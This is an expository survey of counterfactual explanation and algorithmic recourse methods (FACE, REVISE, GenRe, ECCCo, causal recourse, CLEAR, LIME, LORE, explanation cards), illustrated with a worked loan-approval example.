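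The bank can delete links that nobody could follow, such as those between people of different sexes or from an older person to a younger one. An applicant can delete more, such as any that involve a divorce. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this kind of knowledge essential, because the density of the data does not show which changes are possible or acceptable.

The evidence for FACE is limited. The paper tests it on an artificial dataset with two features and on two handwritten zeros, which it turns into eights through a series of real digits, and leaves tests on real-world data for later. Large datasets are also a problem because a widely used implementation stores a number for every pair of cases, which means ten billion numbers for 100,000 customers. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a fraction of its data for this reason. *Counterfactual Explanations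 via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) avoids the problem by starting from a known counterfactual and building a small graph towards it.

A more basic weakness is that Ana and Ben are different people. The link between them shows that their files are similar, not that anyone in Ana's position ever reached Ben's.

### Searching inside a generator

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, allow new cases but try to keep them realistic. Their method, REVISE, starts by training a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, on the same data as the classifier. The encoder compresses a case into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a case. REVISE then runs the usual gradient search on the code z instead of on the features,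 minimising

loss(f(G(z)), approved) + λ c(x, G(z))

where G is the decoder and c is the distance from the original case x.

Suppose the decoder for the loan data has learned that customers lie along a line, with income = 4 + 2z and debt = 2 − z. The applicant is at z = 0. Her score as z changes is 2(4 + 2z) − 3(2 − z) − 4 = 7z − 2, which reaches 0 at z = 0.29. REVISE would return income 4.57 and debt 1.71. This point is 0.64 away from her, while the nearest counterfactual overall is 0.55 away.

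A real decoder only approximates the data, so it can still produce unrealistic examples. Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit card clients for whom a classifier predicted default. For one client, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status, which Joshi and colleagues reasonably call unrealistic. REVISE spread its changes over seven features. With a neural network as the classifier, however, it gave the client a latest bill of 2,060 but a largest bill over six months of 1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. It also cut the latest payment from 80 to zero, although paying less is an implausible way to avoid default.

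For images, *Clarity* (2022) found that REVISE produced cleaner counterfactuals than a search over pixels, though some were still unrealistic. Using a generator also does not rule out adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one latent-space counterfactual method and one latent-space attack have the same objective if they share a generator and every feature can change.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, tested the counterfactual method REVISE on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. REVISE changed the classifier's label for 98% of the photographs. But its counterfactuals averaged −0.48 on a score that is positive when a counterfactual lies among real images of the new class, so most of the images relabelled as dogs probably did not look like dogs to people.

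Zaher and colleagues' own method starts with a path from the original photo to a real photo of the new class. It shortens this path, measuring length with a network trained to resist adversarial changes, and then moves the endpoint back towards the original for as long as the image keeps the new label. It changed the label slightly less often, in 95% of cases, and scored 0.74. They designed that score and compute it from the same kind of robust features that their method optimises, so the gap may overstate the method's advantage. The result for REVISE is still a clear warning that a high rate of changed labels is little evidence that an image explains anything.

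Diffusion models, a later kind of image generator, learn to remove noise. They make a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, a program adds some noise to the original photo and steers each denoising step towards the target label. More noise at the start allows a bigger change. Augustin and colleagues applied diffusion models to visual counterfactuals in 2022. The steering still relies on the classifier's gradients, so a better generator reduces the risk of adversarial results but doesn't remove it.

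### Sampling instead of searching

Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025), in *From Search to Sampling*, argue that the search is the weak point. Even when a generator has learned the data well, a gradient search can push its latent code into regions where it produces poor cases. In one of their two-feature examples, a latent-space method sent many different people to the same point, far from any real case. Their alternative, GenRe, is a generator that takes a refused case and directly produces a counterfactual.

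Training such a generator would normally require examples of refused people paired with good counterfactuals, and no dataset contains them. Garg and colleagues make the pairs from ordinary data. For each refused case x, they pick a case x⁺ that had the good outcome and that the classifier also approves with high confidence. The probability of picking x⁺ is proportional to

exp(−λ × cost(x, x⁺))

With GenRe's setting of λ = 5, a candidate at a cost of 0.4 has weight e⁻² = 0.135 and one at a cost of 0.6 has weight e⁻³ = 0.050. If these are the only two candidates, GenRe trains on the closer one 73% of the time. The generator is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it produces a counterfactual's features one by one. For each person, GenRe draws ten samples and keeps the one the classifier rates highest.

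To test the method, Garg and colleagues trained a random forest to supply the "true" outcomes and gave none of the methods access to it. They count a counterfactual as valid if the forest predicts the favorable outcome for it, which is stricter than requiring that prediction from the classifier available to the methods. Cost is the sum of absolute changes, and plausibility is the share of counterfactuals that an outlier detector does not flag. Each cell below gives cost, validity and plausibility in that order.

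| Method | Adult (income) | COMPAS (criminal justice) | HELOC (home credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.31 / 51% / 76% | 0.20 / 59% / 23% | 0.79 / 35% / 97% |
| CRUDS (latent space) | 3.17 / 100% / 96% | 1.10 / 98% / 100% | 4.30 / 100% / 57% |
| Guided diffusion | 3.11 / 99% / 83% | 2.18 / 100% / 69% | 3.14 / 98% / 97% |
| Nearest good past case | 0.47 / 85% / 89% | 0.45 / 99% / 97% | 1.57 / 96% / 99% |
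| GenRe | 0.69 / 100% / 98% | 0.51 / 99% / 97% | 2.01 / 100% / 100% |

GenRe requires less than half as much change as CRUDS on all three datasets and is about as valid. The method in the row above GenRe looks up the nearest past case that had a good outcome and a confident approval, so it needs no generator. On COMPAS, this lookup is as valid as GenRe and requires less change. On the other two datasets, GenRe is more valid but requires 28% to 47% more change. A lender with plenty of past cases has good reason to try the lookup first.

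### When a realistic counterfactual flatters the model

Making a counterfactual more plausible can make it less faithful, meaning that it agrees less with what the model has learned. Suppose the bank has a bad model that ignores debt and approves anyone with an income of at least 5. With the same decoder as before, REVISE would move the code to z = 0.5 and return an income of 5 and a debt of 1.5. The applicant, who only has to earn $10,000 more, would wrongly conclude that she also has to owe $5,000 less, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the bank takes debt into account. The debt fell because the decoder has learned that, among these customers, higher incomes go with lower debts.

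GenRe and FACE both return profiles based on real, successful customers, which can make a poor model look sensible. Better generators make this problem worse because their profiles are more convincing.

ECCCo, the method proposed in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), uses the classifier instead to judge what is realistic. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which uses such counterfactuals during training, explains that ECCCo changes the features directly, whereas REVISE changes an autoencoder's encoding of them. ECCCo borrows from energy-based modelling, which treats the negative of a classifier's raw score for a class as an energy. Inputs with low energy are those the classifier treats as typical of the class, so the search adds this energy to its objective as a penalty, alongside the distance. ECCCo also uses conformal prediction, which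 gives each input a set of possible labels, to steer the search away from inputs the classifier is unsure about.

In the example, the energy for approval falls as income rises and does not depend on debt. Changing debt would add distance without lowering the energy, so the search leaves it at 2. The applicant learns that only income counts, and the auditor sees that the model has a flaw.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* claims, based on its own experiments, that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned realistic explanations of the data. If so, an absurd counterfactual from ECCCo would indicate a problem with the model rather than the search. But experiments on a limited set of models cannot establish an "if and only if", and the paper acknowledges that its scope limits how far the results generalise.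 The loan formula is an example of a model with such a problem. Its energy keeps falling as income rises and debt shrinks, so it treats an applicant with an income of $10 million as more typical of approved customers than any real customer. It captures the fact that higher income and lower debt favour approval, but not the range of incomes and debts that approved customers actually have. Many accurate classifiers probably share this defect, because they are trained only to separate the classes.

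An auditor should therefore prefer a faithful counterfactual, even if it is unrealistic. An applicant who wants a plan needs a realistic one, but nobody should present it to her as a description of how the model works.

### From a profile to an action

Even a realistic profile is not yet a plan, as the applicant who borrowed to move for a better-paid job found out. A structural causal model describes such side effects with one equation per feature. Each equation gives the feature's causes and a personal remainder that covers everything else about the person. Suppose that people who earn more also borrow more:

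debt = 0.25 × income + u

Judea Pearl's procedure for working out what would happen to a particular person has three steps. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera applied it to recourse. For the applicant, the steps are as follows.

1. **Abduction** works out her remainder from her real values. Since 2 = 0.25 × 4 + u, her u is 1.
2. **Action** sets the feature she changes to its new value, whatever normally determines it. She raises her income to 5.
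3. **Prediction** recalculates everything that depends on that feature, keeping her remainder. Her debt becomes 0.25 × 5 + 1 = 2.25, and her score is 10 − 6.75 − 4 = −0.75.

That is still a refusal. To reach a score of 0, she needs an income of 5.6, which means a raise of $16,000 instead of $10,000. Abduction matters because she borrows more than other people on her income. If u is 0 for a typical customer, then a typical customer with an income of 5 has a debt of 1.25 and a score of 2.25. Judging by typical customers, a $10,000 raise would have seemed more than enough for her.

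Paying off debt works differently because, in this model, debt depends on income but income does not depend on debt. If she cuts her debt by 0.67, nothing else changes and her score is 0. Reversing the direction of influence would change the right action but not the nearest counterfactual under a given distance.

The usual objection is that nobody knows these equations. In the example, everything depends on the number 0.25.

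| Change in debt for each extra dollar of income | Raise she needs |
|---|---|
| Falls by 50 cents | $5,700 |
| No change | $10,000 |
| Rises by 25 cents | $16,000 |
| Rises by 67 cents or more | No raise is enough |

Records of customers' incomes and debts do not by themselves show whether one affects the other. The two can rise together because people with higher incomes borrow more, because people with debts look for better-paid work, or because a third factor, such as living in an expensive city, raises both. Joshi and colleagues note that such hidden common causes can make it impossible to identify a causal effect from the data.

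Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues plan for this uncertainty. Suppose the bank believes that each extra dollar of income adds between 0 and 40 cents of debt, with every value equally likely. A raise of $16,000 then has a 63% chance of being enough. Safer advice, with a 95% chance of success, requires a much larger raise of $23,300. Their approach also assumes that the causal graph, the list of which features affect which, is correct.

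Another reply is to recommend actions whose success does not depend on the unknown numbers. Paying off $6,700 of debt works in every row of the table. The bank only has to know that paying it off won't reduce her income, which is much easier to find out than the size of an effect.

Others hope that patterns in the data can replace the causal graph. *RealAC* (2025) trains its generator to match the way features vary together, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that staying close to the data reduces problems from side effects. This probably does filter out some impossible combinations, but the applicant can't learn from it whether a raise will increase her debt, since several graphs can fit the same data. Joshi and colleagues also adapt REVISE to models that estimate treatment effects, using the latent code to represent hidden common causes, but this relies on the generator having recovered those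 causes correctly.

### Improving the score or improving the prospects

Suppose the bank adds 2 points for anyone with a savings account, because past customers with savings accounts repaid more often. They did so because cautious people tend to open such accounts. The applicant opens one with a deposit of $1, her score rises from −2 to 0, and the bank approves her. Her action was cheap and honest, and a correct causal model of the features would have predicted the approval, but her chance of repaying the loan has not changed.

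Researchers call it gaming when a person changes the score without changing what the score is supposed to predict. Improvement changes the person's real prospects as well. Freiesleben's applicant with the imaginary pets games the model by lying, but the savings account shows that gaming doesn't require a lie. To tell gaming from improvement, the bank can add repayment to the causal model and run the same three steps with repayment as the outcome instead of approval. Paying off debt counts as improvement because it leaves the applicant with more money each month for the new loan, but opening the savings account doesn't.

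Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible does not rule out changes that only game the system. Garg and colleagues want counterfactuals to be typical of approved people partly to prevent such gaming, but an applicant who opens a savings account just to get approved looks like many approved customers. In their experiment, the hidden forest that represented the underlying standard rejected between 41% and 65% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's search, which shows that a counterfactual can pass a model without meeting the standard behind it. But the forest also learned from patterns in data, so it would favor a savings account as readily as any other model.

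Gaming can hurt the applicant as well as the bank. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that someone who follows a counterfactual into a region where the model is unreliable may get the loan and then default on it. But some refusals are mistakes. If the applicant would have repaid anyway, opening the savings account corrects the bank's error without harming either of them.

A bank still has good reason not to recommend such changes. If many applicants open an account because the bank told them to, having one no longer distinguishes cautious people from others, and a retrained model may no longer use it. The bank can avoid this by recommending only changes that improve repayment, but then it has to know what causes repayment, and its records cover only people it has already lent to.

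## Local models checked against counterfactuals

By Woodward's standard, a counterfactual alone explains little because it leaves out the general relationship between the features and the decision. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) therefore gives people both a counterfactual and an equation that approximates the model near their case.

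In one example, a bank's model assigns Mr Jones a 0.75 probability of defaulting. He learns that he would have got the loan with a salary of $35,000 instead of $32,000, or with $33,000 and more than five years in his job. He can't learn from either counterfactual how much each feature contributed to the 0.75, or how the features interact. For instance, years of employment might matter only for people who earn less than $34,000. He could learn both from an equation, as long as it is accurate all the way from his real case to the counterfactuals.

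### A line fitted near the case

The best-known way to get a local equation is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016. LIME generates synthetic cases, queries the model for a probability for each one, and fits a linear equation to the results. Cases near the person count for more. A case at distance d has weight

√(e^(−d²/w²))

where w is a width that the user can set. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, or 1.5 for a model with four features. A synthetic case at distance 1.5 then has weight 0.61, and one at distance 3 has weight 0.14. The coefficients of the fitted equation are the explanation, since they show which features raised or lowered the probability and by how much.

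LIME displays the coefficients of its local equation but not the probability that the equation gives for the case being explained. White and d'Avila Garcez recovered those probabilities for an example in LIME's online tutorial, a random forest that classifies irises. In about 20% of explanations, the equation was off by more than 0.4, which a user could not have known from the coefficients alone.

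An equation can also match the model at the person's case but misplace the decision boundary. In one version of the loan model, each extra dollar of income adds less to the score than the one before. With debt fixed at 2, a raise of t gives the applicant a score of −2 + 2t − 0.4t². Near her present income the score rises by 2 points per unit, so a line fitted there puts the boundary at a raise of 1. But her score at that raise would be −0.4, which is still a refusal. She needs a raise of 1.38.

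### How CLEAR works

White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression), measures this kind of mistake and tries to reduce it.

1. For each feature, the program starts at the person's real value and moves away in regular steps, holding everything else fixed and querying the model each time. It stops when the decision switches or the feature reaches the end of its allowed range. The size of the change that switched the decision is the actual boundary change for that feature.
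2. It generates 50,000 synthetic cases and labels them with the model's predictions.
3. It keeps about 200 of these cases as the neighbourhood. It sorts the cases into three bands by predicted probability, one of them around the decision boundary, and takes the cases nearest to the person from each band in equal numbers.
4. It fits an equation to the neighbourhood by stepwise regression, a procedure that selects which terms to include. The terms can be squares, which allow for curves, or products of two features, which allow for interactions. The fitted curve must pass through the person's real case.
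5. It solves the equation for the change in each feature that would reach the boundary, and compares this estimate with the actual change from the first step. The absolute difference is the counterfactual fidelity error. In the loan example, the fitted line estimated a raise of 1 and the actual figure was 1.38, so the error is 0.38.
6. The user can change the settings, such as the number of terms, and see how the errors respond.

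The program can optionally add the counterfactuals from the first step to the neighbourhood before it fits the equation. Each one gets a weight of 10, compared with 1 for an ordinary synthetic case. They act as soft constraints, pulling the curve towards the true boundary without forcing it to go through them.

The balanced neighbourhood is the most debatable step, because if a person is far from the decision boundary, a neighbourhood that reaches it is no longer very local. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that the explanation has to cover the boundary because it is meant to show what would have changed the decision. In their tests, choosing the nearest cases without balancing them lowered fidelity. Still, for someone far from the boundary, a simple equation has to fit a larger region and is less likely to fit it well.

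In CLEAR's worked example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes, with the decision boundary at 0.5. CLEAR's equation used glucose, glucose squared and blood pressure, and gave an estimated glucose change of −0.512 (in rescaled, not clinical, units) to reach that boundary. The search had found an actual change of −0.557, so the fidelity error was 0.045. (The squared term has opposite signs in two lines of the printed derivation, so readers can't use the equation to check the estimate.) The error is small, but if the patient's glucose fell by only the estimated amount, the network would still classify them as diabetic. The search result is therefore a better guide to how much to change, while the equation is useful as an account of how the features work together.

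### CLEAR and LIME on five datasets

White and d'Avila Garcez compared the two methods on five public datasets. The models were a support vector machine for the iris data and neural networks for the rest. For each dataset, they explained 100 test cases and repeated the experiment 20 times with new synthetic data. They ran LIME's sampling and regression procedures with 15,000 synthetic cases and several kernel widths, then solved LIME's equations for the boundary. The table shows the share of boundary changes that each method estimated with an error below 0.25, excluding changes that would take a feature outside the training data's range.

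| Method | Adult (income) | Iris | Pima (diabetes) | Credit default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, counterfactuals added to the regression | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |
| CLEAR, without them | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |

The top row makes CLEAR look better than it is, because its regressions were fitted partly to the boundary points that the test then used to score them. In the loan example, a straight line from the applicant's case to the true boundary at 1.38 has zero fidelity error, but for a raise of 0.5 it gives a score of −1.28 instead of the model's −1.10. The middle row is a fairer comparison with LIME, and CLEAR still has a large lead there, averaging 62% against LIME's 20%.

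The threshold also allows large errors. An estimate for the diabetes patient, who needed a change of 0.557, could have been wrong by 40% and still counted as a success. By that standard, CLEAR without added counterfactuals failed on most of the boundary changes in the credit data, which had the most features.

Ribeiro and colleagues didn't design LIME to locate decision boundaries, so one could object to judging it on how well it does so. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge this, but argue that the measure is appropriate for anyone who accepts Woodward's and Miller's accounts of what an explanation must do. Their argument seems right for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, but it is weaker for an engineer who only wants a rough ranking of features. An equation can misplace the boundary and still rank the features correctly, and the experiment didn't test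 rankings.

In these tests, the usual measures of fit were a poor guide to the boundary. On the credit data, LIME's equations put over 94% of cases in the right class, but only 12% of their boundary estimates were within the threshold. In one run on the income data, when CLEAR's equations were not required to pass through the case being explained, they accounted for 97% of the variation in the neighbourhood, but only 59% of their boundary estimates were within the threshold.

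Higher fidelity also requires longer equations, which are harder to read. On the income data, CLEAR without added counterfactuals reached 35% fidelity with up to 8 terms in the equation and 80% with up to 14. Few applicants could follow an equation with 14 terms. CLEAR's reports can substitute the person's own values for most features, leaving a short equation in the one or two she cares about. White and d'Avila Garcez had not tested whether people understand the result.

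### What one-feature searches leave out

CLEAR searches by changing one feature at a time, so it would not find Mr Jones's second counterfactual, which combines a slightly higher salary with a longer time in his job. White and d'Avila Garcez mention counterfactuals with several changes as future work.

The limit also weakens the fidelity error as a test. If years of employment stay fixed while salary varies, an interaction between the two can't be distinguished from the effect of salary alone. An equation could therefore misjudge how much of the change comes from each and still estimate every one-feature change perfectly. This means the fidelity error doesn't check interactions, which were half of the argument for having an equation.

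Running time is a smaller problem. A batch of 100 cases took 40 to 80 minutes on a desktop computer, or 24 to 48 seconds each. That is fast enough for a single complaint but slow for a lender that wants to explain thousands of refusals a day.

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) introduces CLEAR Image, a version for images that removes the one-feature limit. CLEAR Image starts with a chest X-ray that a classifier labels as showing fluid around the lungs, and uses an image generator to make a healthy version. It divides both images into segments, swaps in every combination of up to four healthy segments, and queries the classifier each time. Replacing a single segment was enough to change the label for only 17% of the X-rays. Another 78% needed two, three or four replacements, and 5% had no counterfactual within that limit.

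Some of these images had two or more diseased segments, each enough alone to give a probability above 0.99. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the standard example is a prisoner whom several soldiers shoot at once. Replacing only one of these segments leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so a search that replaces one segment at a time would suggest that none of them matters. CLEAR Image's equation reveals such cases because it includes a weight for each segment. A score above 4.6 meant a probability above 0.99. In one X-ray, the all-healthy version scored −4.9, and one diseased segment alone raised the score by 11.7 to 6.8. White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17% of the X-rays.

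CLEAR Image's fidelity error is a difference between probabilities, so it is not comparable with the errors on tabular data. For one X-ray with four segments replaced, the equation gave 0.08 and the classifier 0.09, an error of 0.01.

White and colleagues also report that CLEAR Image was better than methods including LIME at highlighting the regions that should matter, by an average of 27% on X-rays and 31% on artificial images. A hospital doctor marked those regions on the X-rays, so the test rewards agreement with the doctor, but a classifier may rely on something the doctor would ignore. The X-ray comparison was also uneven, because White and colleagues restricted CLEAR Image's generated changes to the lungs. Only its rivals could highlight anything outside them. If the classifier had relied on a mark at the edge of the film, CLEAR Image would have missed it. The method also requires training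 an image generator first.

### Rules instead of equations

A local model can also be a set of rules. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed LORE in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). It returns one rule for the decision and one or more counterfactual rules for reversing it. LORE builds its neighbourhood by genetic search, starting from copies of the case being explained. One run looks for nearby cases with the same decision, and another looks for nearby cases with the opposite decision. LORE then trains a decision tree on the cases from both runs.

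In the example used to illustrate LORE, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. His path through the decision tree gives the rule "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or less: deny". Of the four paths that lead to approval, LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions he doesn't meet. Here it keeps two, which he could satisfy by either earning more than 900 or having a different type of job.

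A rule is easier to read than an equation and states which features have to stay as they are, but it is worse at describing trade-offs. For the applicant with income 4 and debt 2, "income at least 5 and debt at most 2" is a correct rule for approval under the original loan formula. She could also have got the loan with income 4.4 and debt 1.6, which the rule leaves out and an equation would include. A decision tree needs many small boxes to follow a sloping boundary. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a fidelity of 0.56 for an ordinary decision tree on a diabetes dataset, compared with 0.89 for a linear equation.

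LORE's counterfactual rules have a more serious weakness, which shows up in Guidotti and colleagues' own results. The tree agreed with the model on 96% of the original cases, but on only about 59% of the counterfactual cases they built from the rules. For roughly four in ten of these counterfactuals, the tree predicted a reversal that did not occur in the model's output. The other ways they tried of generating a neighbourhood did worse. CLEAR avoids this problem because its counterfactuals come from querying the model directly. A bank using LORE could also check each counterfactual with the model before giving it to anyone.

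Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, tested LORE against two other rule methods and their own, T-CREx. T-CREx trains a single tree on the whole dataset and keeps a rule only if it covers enough realistic cases and the model gives nearly all of them the desired outcome. Its stricter setting produced the most accurate rules on eight of nine datasets and required less change than LORE on seven, though T-CREx doesn't try to minimise distance. It processed all the test cases together in under five seconds. These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest that building a new neighbourhood for every person may be unnecessary. T-CREx can't exclude impossible changes, so its recommendations can include becoming younger.

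### Tests of CLEAR's ingredients

No one seems to have tested CLEAR independently. Other researchers have tried changes to LIME that resemble parts of CLEAR, and their results were encouraging.

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require a linear equation to match the model's output exactly for the person's case, as CLEAR does. In their example, a borrower's 8% interest rate is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. To compare their equations with LIME's, they took all the cases to which an equation gives the same value as the person's case and measured how far the model's outputs for those cases differ from its output for the person's case. Their equations consistently had lower errors on this measure. LIME sometimes fitted the neighbourhood better on average, which they attribute to LIME not having to match the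 model's output for the case being explained.

Sampling near the boundary also seems to help. In *ExpProof* (2025), BorderLIME, a variant of LIME that samples this way, had consistently higher fidelity than standard LIME on neural networks. Non-linear equations also fit better than linear ones. *SymTorch* (2026) found this on eight datasets, though with only five cases from each, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* found that a non-linear local model had lower errors than LIME. Both papers measured how well the local model predicts nearby cases. In its run on the income data, CLEAR had an almost perfect fit of this kind but still misjudged about four in ten boundary changes, so these results do not establish that the newer methods find the boundary more accurately.

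## When a counterfactual explanation misleads its reader

People usually infer more from a counterfactual explanation than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 so that she can save $5,000 a year, and to reapply at 34 with the extra $10,000.

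The applicant has learned only that the model approves one profile, with age 32, income $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. She will never apply with that profile. Her plan assumes that being two years older and earning more won't hurt her, and that a balance of $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. She may also tell a colleague with similar finances that he needs about $10,000 more too.

### Monotonicity and two kinds of stability

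Günther and colleagues use these assumptions to define three properties that a counterfactual can have or lack. In the definitions below, x is the applicant's real input, x′ is the counterfactual, and the model approves any input that scores at least t.

- **Monotonicity.** A counterfactual is monotone in a feature if the score stays at t or above however much further that feature rises. The full definition covers a whole set of approved profiles that includes x′, but the set can be x′ alone.
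- **Stability of the counterfactual.** Each feature has a range, with the value in x′ strictly inside it, such that the model approves every profile whose values all fall within their ranges. A range can be unlimited at either end.
- **Stability around the input.** Each feature has a range around the value in x such that the model refuses every profile within the ranges, but approves each of them after the same change, x′ − x.

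All three can fail when the model has a complicated decision boundary, even though the counterfactual the applicant received is correct. Suppose the bank uses a random forest, and several of its few past customers with balances between $14,500 and $16,000 defaulted. The forest may then refuse people in that range, so the applicant would be refused if she saved $15,000. If enough of the trees test whether age is above 33, the bank refuses her at 34 even with $14,000. If they test whether income is above $51,000, it refuses her colleague, who earns $52,000, even after he adds $10,000 to his balance.

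Günther and colleagues found this kind of boundary in a forest of 20 trees that they trained to predict high incomes from Californian census data. Working more hours than the counterfactual required made the prediction unfavourable again. They acknowledge that a bank is unlikely to choose a model with such a strange boundary, but an applicant cannot know whether it did.

Simple models can break some of the assumptions too. The linear loan formula used earlier, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 4 in units of $10,000, is monotone in income. But the counterfactual with income 5 and debt 2 isn't stable, because it scores exactly 0 and an extra $100 of debt would lead to a refusal. An income of 6 with the same debt is stable, because the bank approves everyone with an income above 5.6 and a debt below 2.4. The nearest counterfactual to an applicant always lies at the edge of the approved region, so with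 a continuous score, a stable counterfactual requires more than the smallest change.

### What an applicant can learn about the model

A year earlier, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) had asked in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether someone can learn anything about a model from a single explanation. Their answer depends on what the person already knows. She starts with a set of models she considers possible. Knowing her score, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different score. The explanation then lets her rule out every model for which it would be false. If it rules out no further models, they call it trivial. An explanation that only repeats the decision is trivial, although it is perfectly faithful.

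Ruling out a few models isn't worth much if the remaining ones can still do anything. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set, which measures how well the models in it can fit random labels. To calculate it, pick n applicants at random, flip a coin to give each one a label σ of +1 or −1, and find the model in the set whose scores match the labels best:

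Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The average is over the random applicants and the coin flips. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 or more means approval.

When n = 1 and F contains every continuous function, some model in F matches whatever label the coin gives, so the complexity is 1. The applicant then learns that the model approves one particular profile. A randomly chosen person almost certainly has a different profile, and a continuous function can approve the counterfactual and still give that person any score. The complexity stays at 1, so the counterfactual was uninformative.

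Suppose she learns instead that the model approves everyone in a region that contains 10% of applicants. In 5% of cases, the random person falls in that region and the coin gives −1. The best available score in those cases is 0 instead of 1, so the average score, and with it the complexity, falls to 0.95.

Günther and colleagues prove the general version for continuous functions, differentiable functions and decision trees of unlimited depth. For these sets, a counterfactual that is just some approved profile is uninformative for every model, every person and every n. Giving the person more counterfactuals of this kind doesn't help. The theorem assumes that each individual profile has probability zero, which isn't strictly true of files made up of yes-or-no answers. It holds even if the bank is honest and its software is accurate.

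The result changes if the person has reason to believe the model is simple. A decision tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and a counterfactual uses up one of them, leaving fewer to fit random labels. A limit on how fast the score can change also helps. If the score changes by at most 0.1 for every $1,000, and the applicant learns her counterfactual scores 0.3, she knows the bank approves every profile within $3,000 of it.

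A counterfactual is also informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, even when the model could be any continuous function, because the model must then refuse everyone closer to the applicant. With the linear formula, the nearest counterfactual to the applicant with income 4 and debt 2 was 0.55 away, so everyone whose finances are within $5,500 of hers gets the same refusal. Exact solvers can prove this guarantee for tree ensembles in seconds, so Günther and colleagues are wrong to say that practical methods never provide it. The guarantee is of limited use to the applicant, however, because it covers profiles the bank would refuse and she wants to know which ones it would approve.

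An explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity at all, so even a region that contains one applicant in a million would qualify. But the theorem covers all continuous functions, including many that no training algorithm would produce, and a person who rules those out in advance can learn more from a counterfactual than the theorem suggests. Günther and colleagues say they can't yet measure how simple a model has to be for its explanations to be useful in practice. The theorem shows that the applicant's inferences depend on assumptions about the model, but it doesn't show how often those assumptions are false.

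An explanation that covers only a single decision seems to be enough for someone checking her file for mistakes, but it is not enough for recourse, because several of her details will have changed by the time she reapplies. Günther and colleagues respond more generally to the objection that a local explanation need not cover other cases. They argue that every practical method computes its explanations from the model's behaviour on other inputs, so the explanations should convey something about that behaviour.

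The bank can make counterfactuals informative in two ways. It can restrict the model, for example by building it so that more income never lowers the score and more debt never raises it. The counterfactual with income 5 and debt 2 would then guarantee approval for everyone who earns at least as much and owes no more. Alternatively, the bank can keep the model and add information to the explanation. In the 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative for all continuous functions, provided the person learns the ranges. Monotonicity in one feature at a single counterfactual is not enough, because the guaranteed profiles all lie on a line and a random applicant's profile almost never falls on it.

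### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that banks put this extra information on an explanation card, a short text that accompanies the counterfactual. Their example comes from a decision tree that they trained on old German credit data, with amounts in German marks. The applicant reads that the system refused her because she has no savings, and that she should open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The rest of the card covers how far she can rely on that advice:

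- It works as long as she has more than 100 marks in savings and doesn't open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her may lead to another refusal.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and the same advice.

Few people would guess that opening a checking account could lead a lender to refuse them a loan. A second card, for a tree that predicts income, describes a person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The counterfactual is a master's degree and 32 hours. The advice still holds if she works more than 32 hours. Even more oddly, it holds only if her education does not exceed a master's degree, so a reader who assumed that a doctorate must be at least as good would have no guarantee of a favourable prediction.

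The ranges are easy to compute for a single decision tree. Suppose a tree first refuses everyone with an income of 4.5 or less, then approves those remaining who have a debt of at most 1.5. The refused applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 2, and her counterfactual is an income of 5 and a debt of 1.4.

1. The program follows the counterfactual down the tree and collects the tests it passes. They give the region in which the counterfactual is stable: income above 4.5 and debt up to 1.5.
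2. It does the same for the applicant's real input, which gives the region of people refused at the same leaf: income up to 4.5, with any debt.
3. It shifts the approved region back by the recommended change, a raise of 1 and a debt reduction of 0.6. This gives everyone who would end up in the approved region after making that change: income above 3.5 and debt up to 2.1.
4. It takes the overlap of the regions from steps 2 and 3. Everyone with an income between 3.5 and 4.5 and a debt of up to 2.1 gets a refusal now, and would get the loan after making the same change as the applicant.

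A text template then turns the numbers into sentences. Günther and colleagues found the counterfactuals with the genetic search in the DiCE software and considered only features that a person might be able to change.

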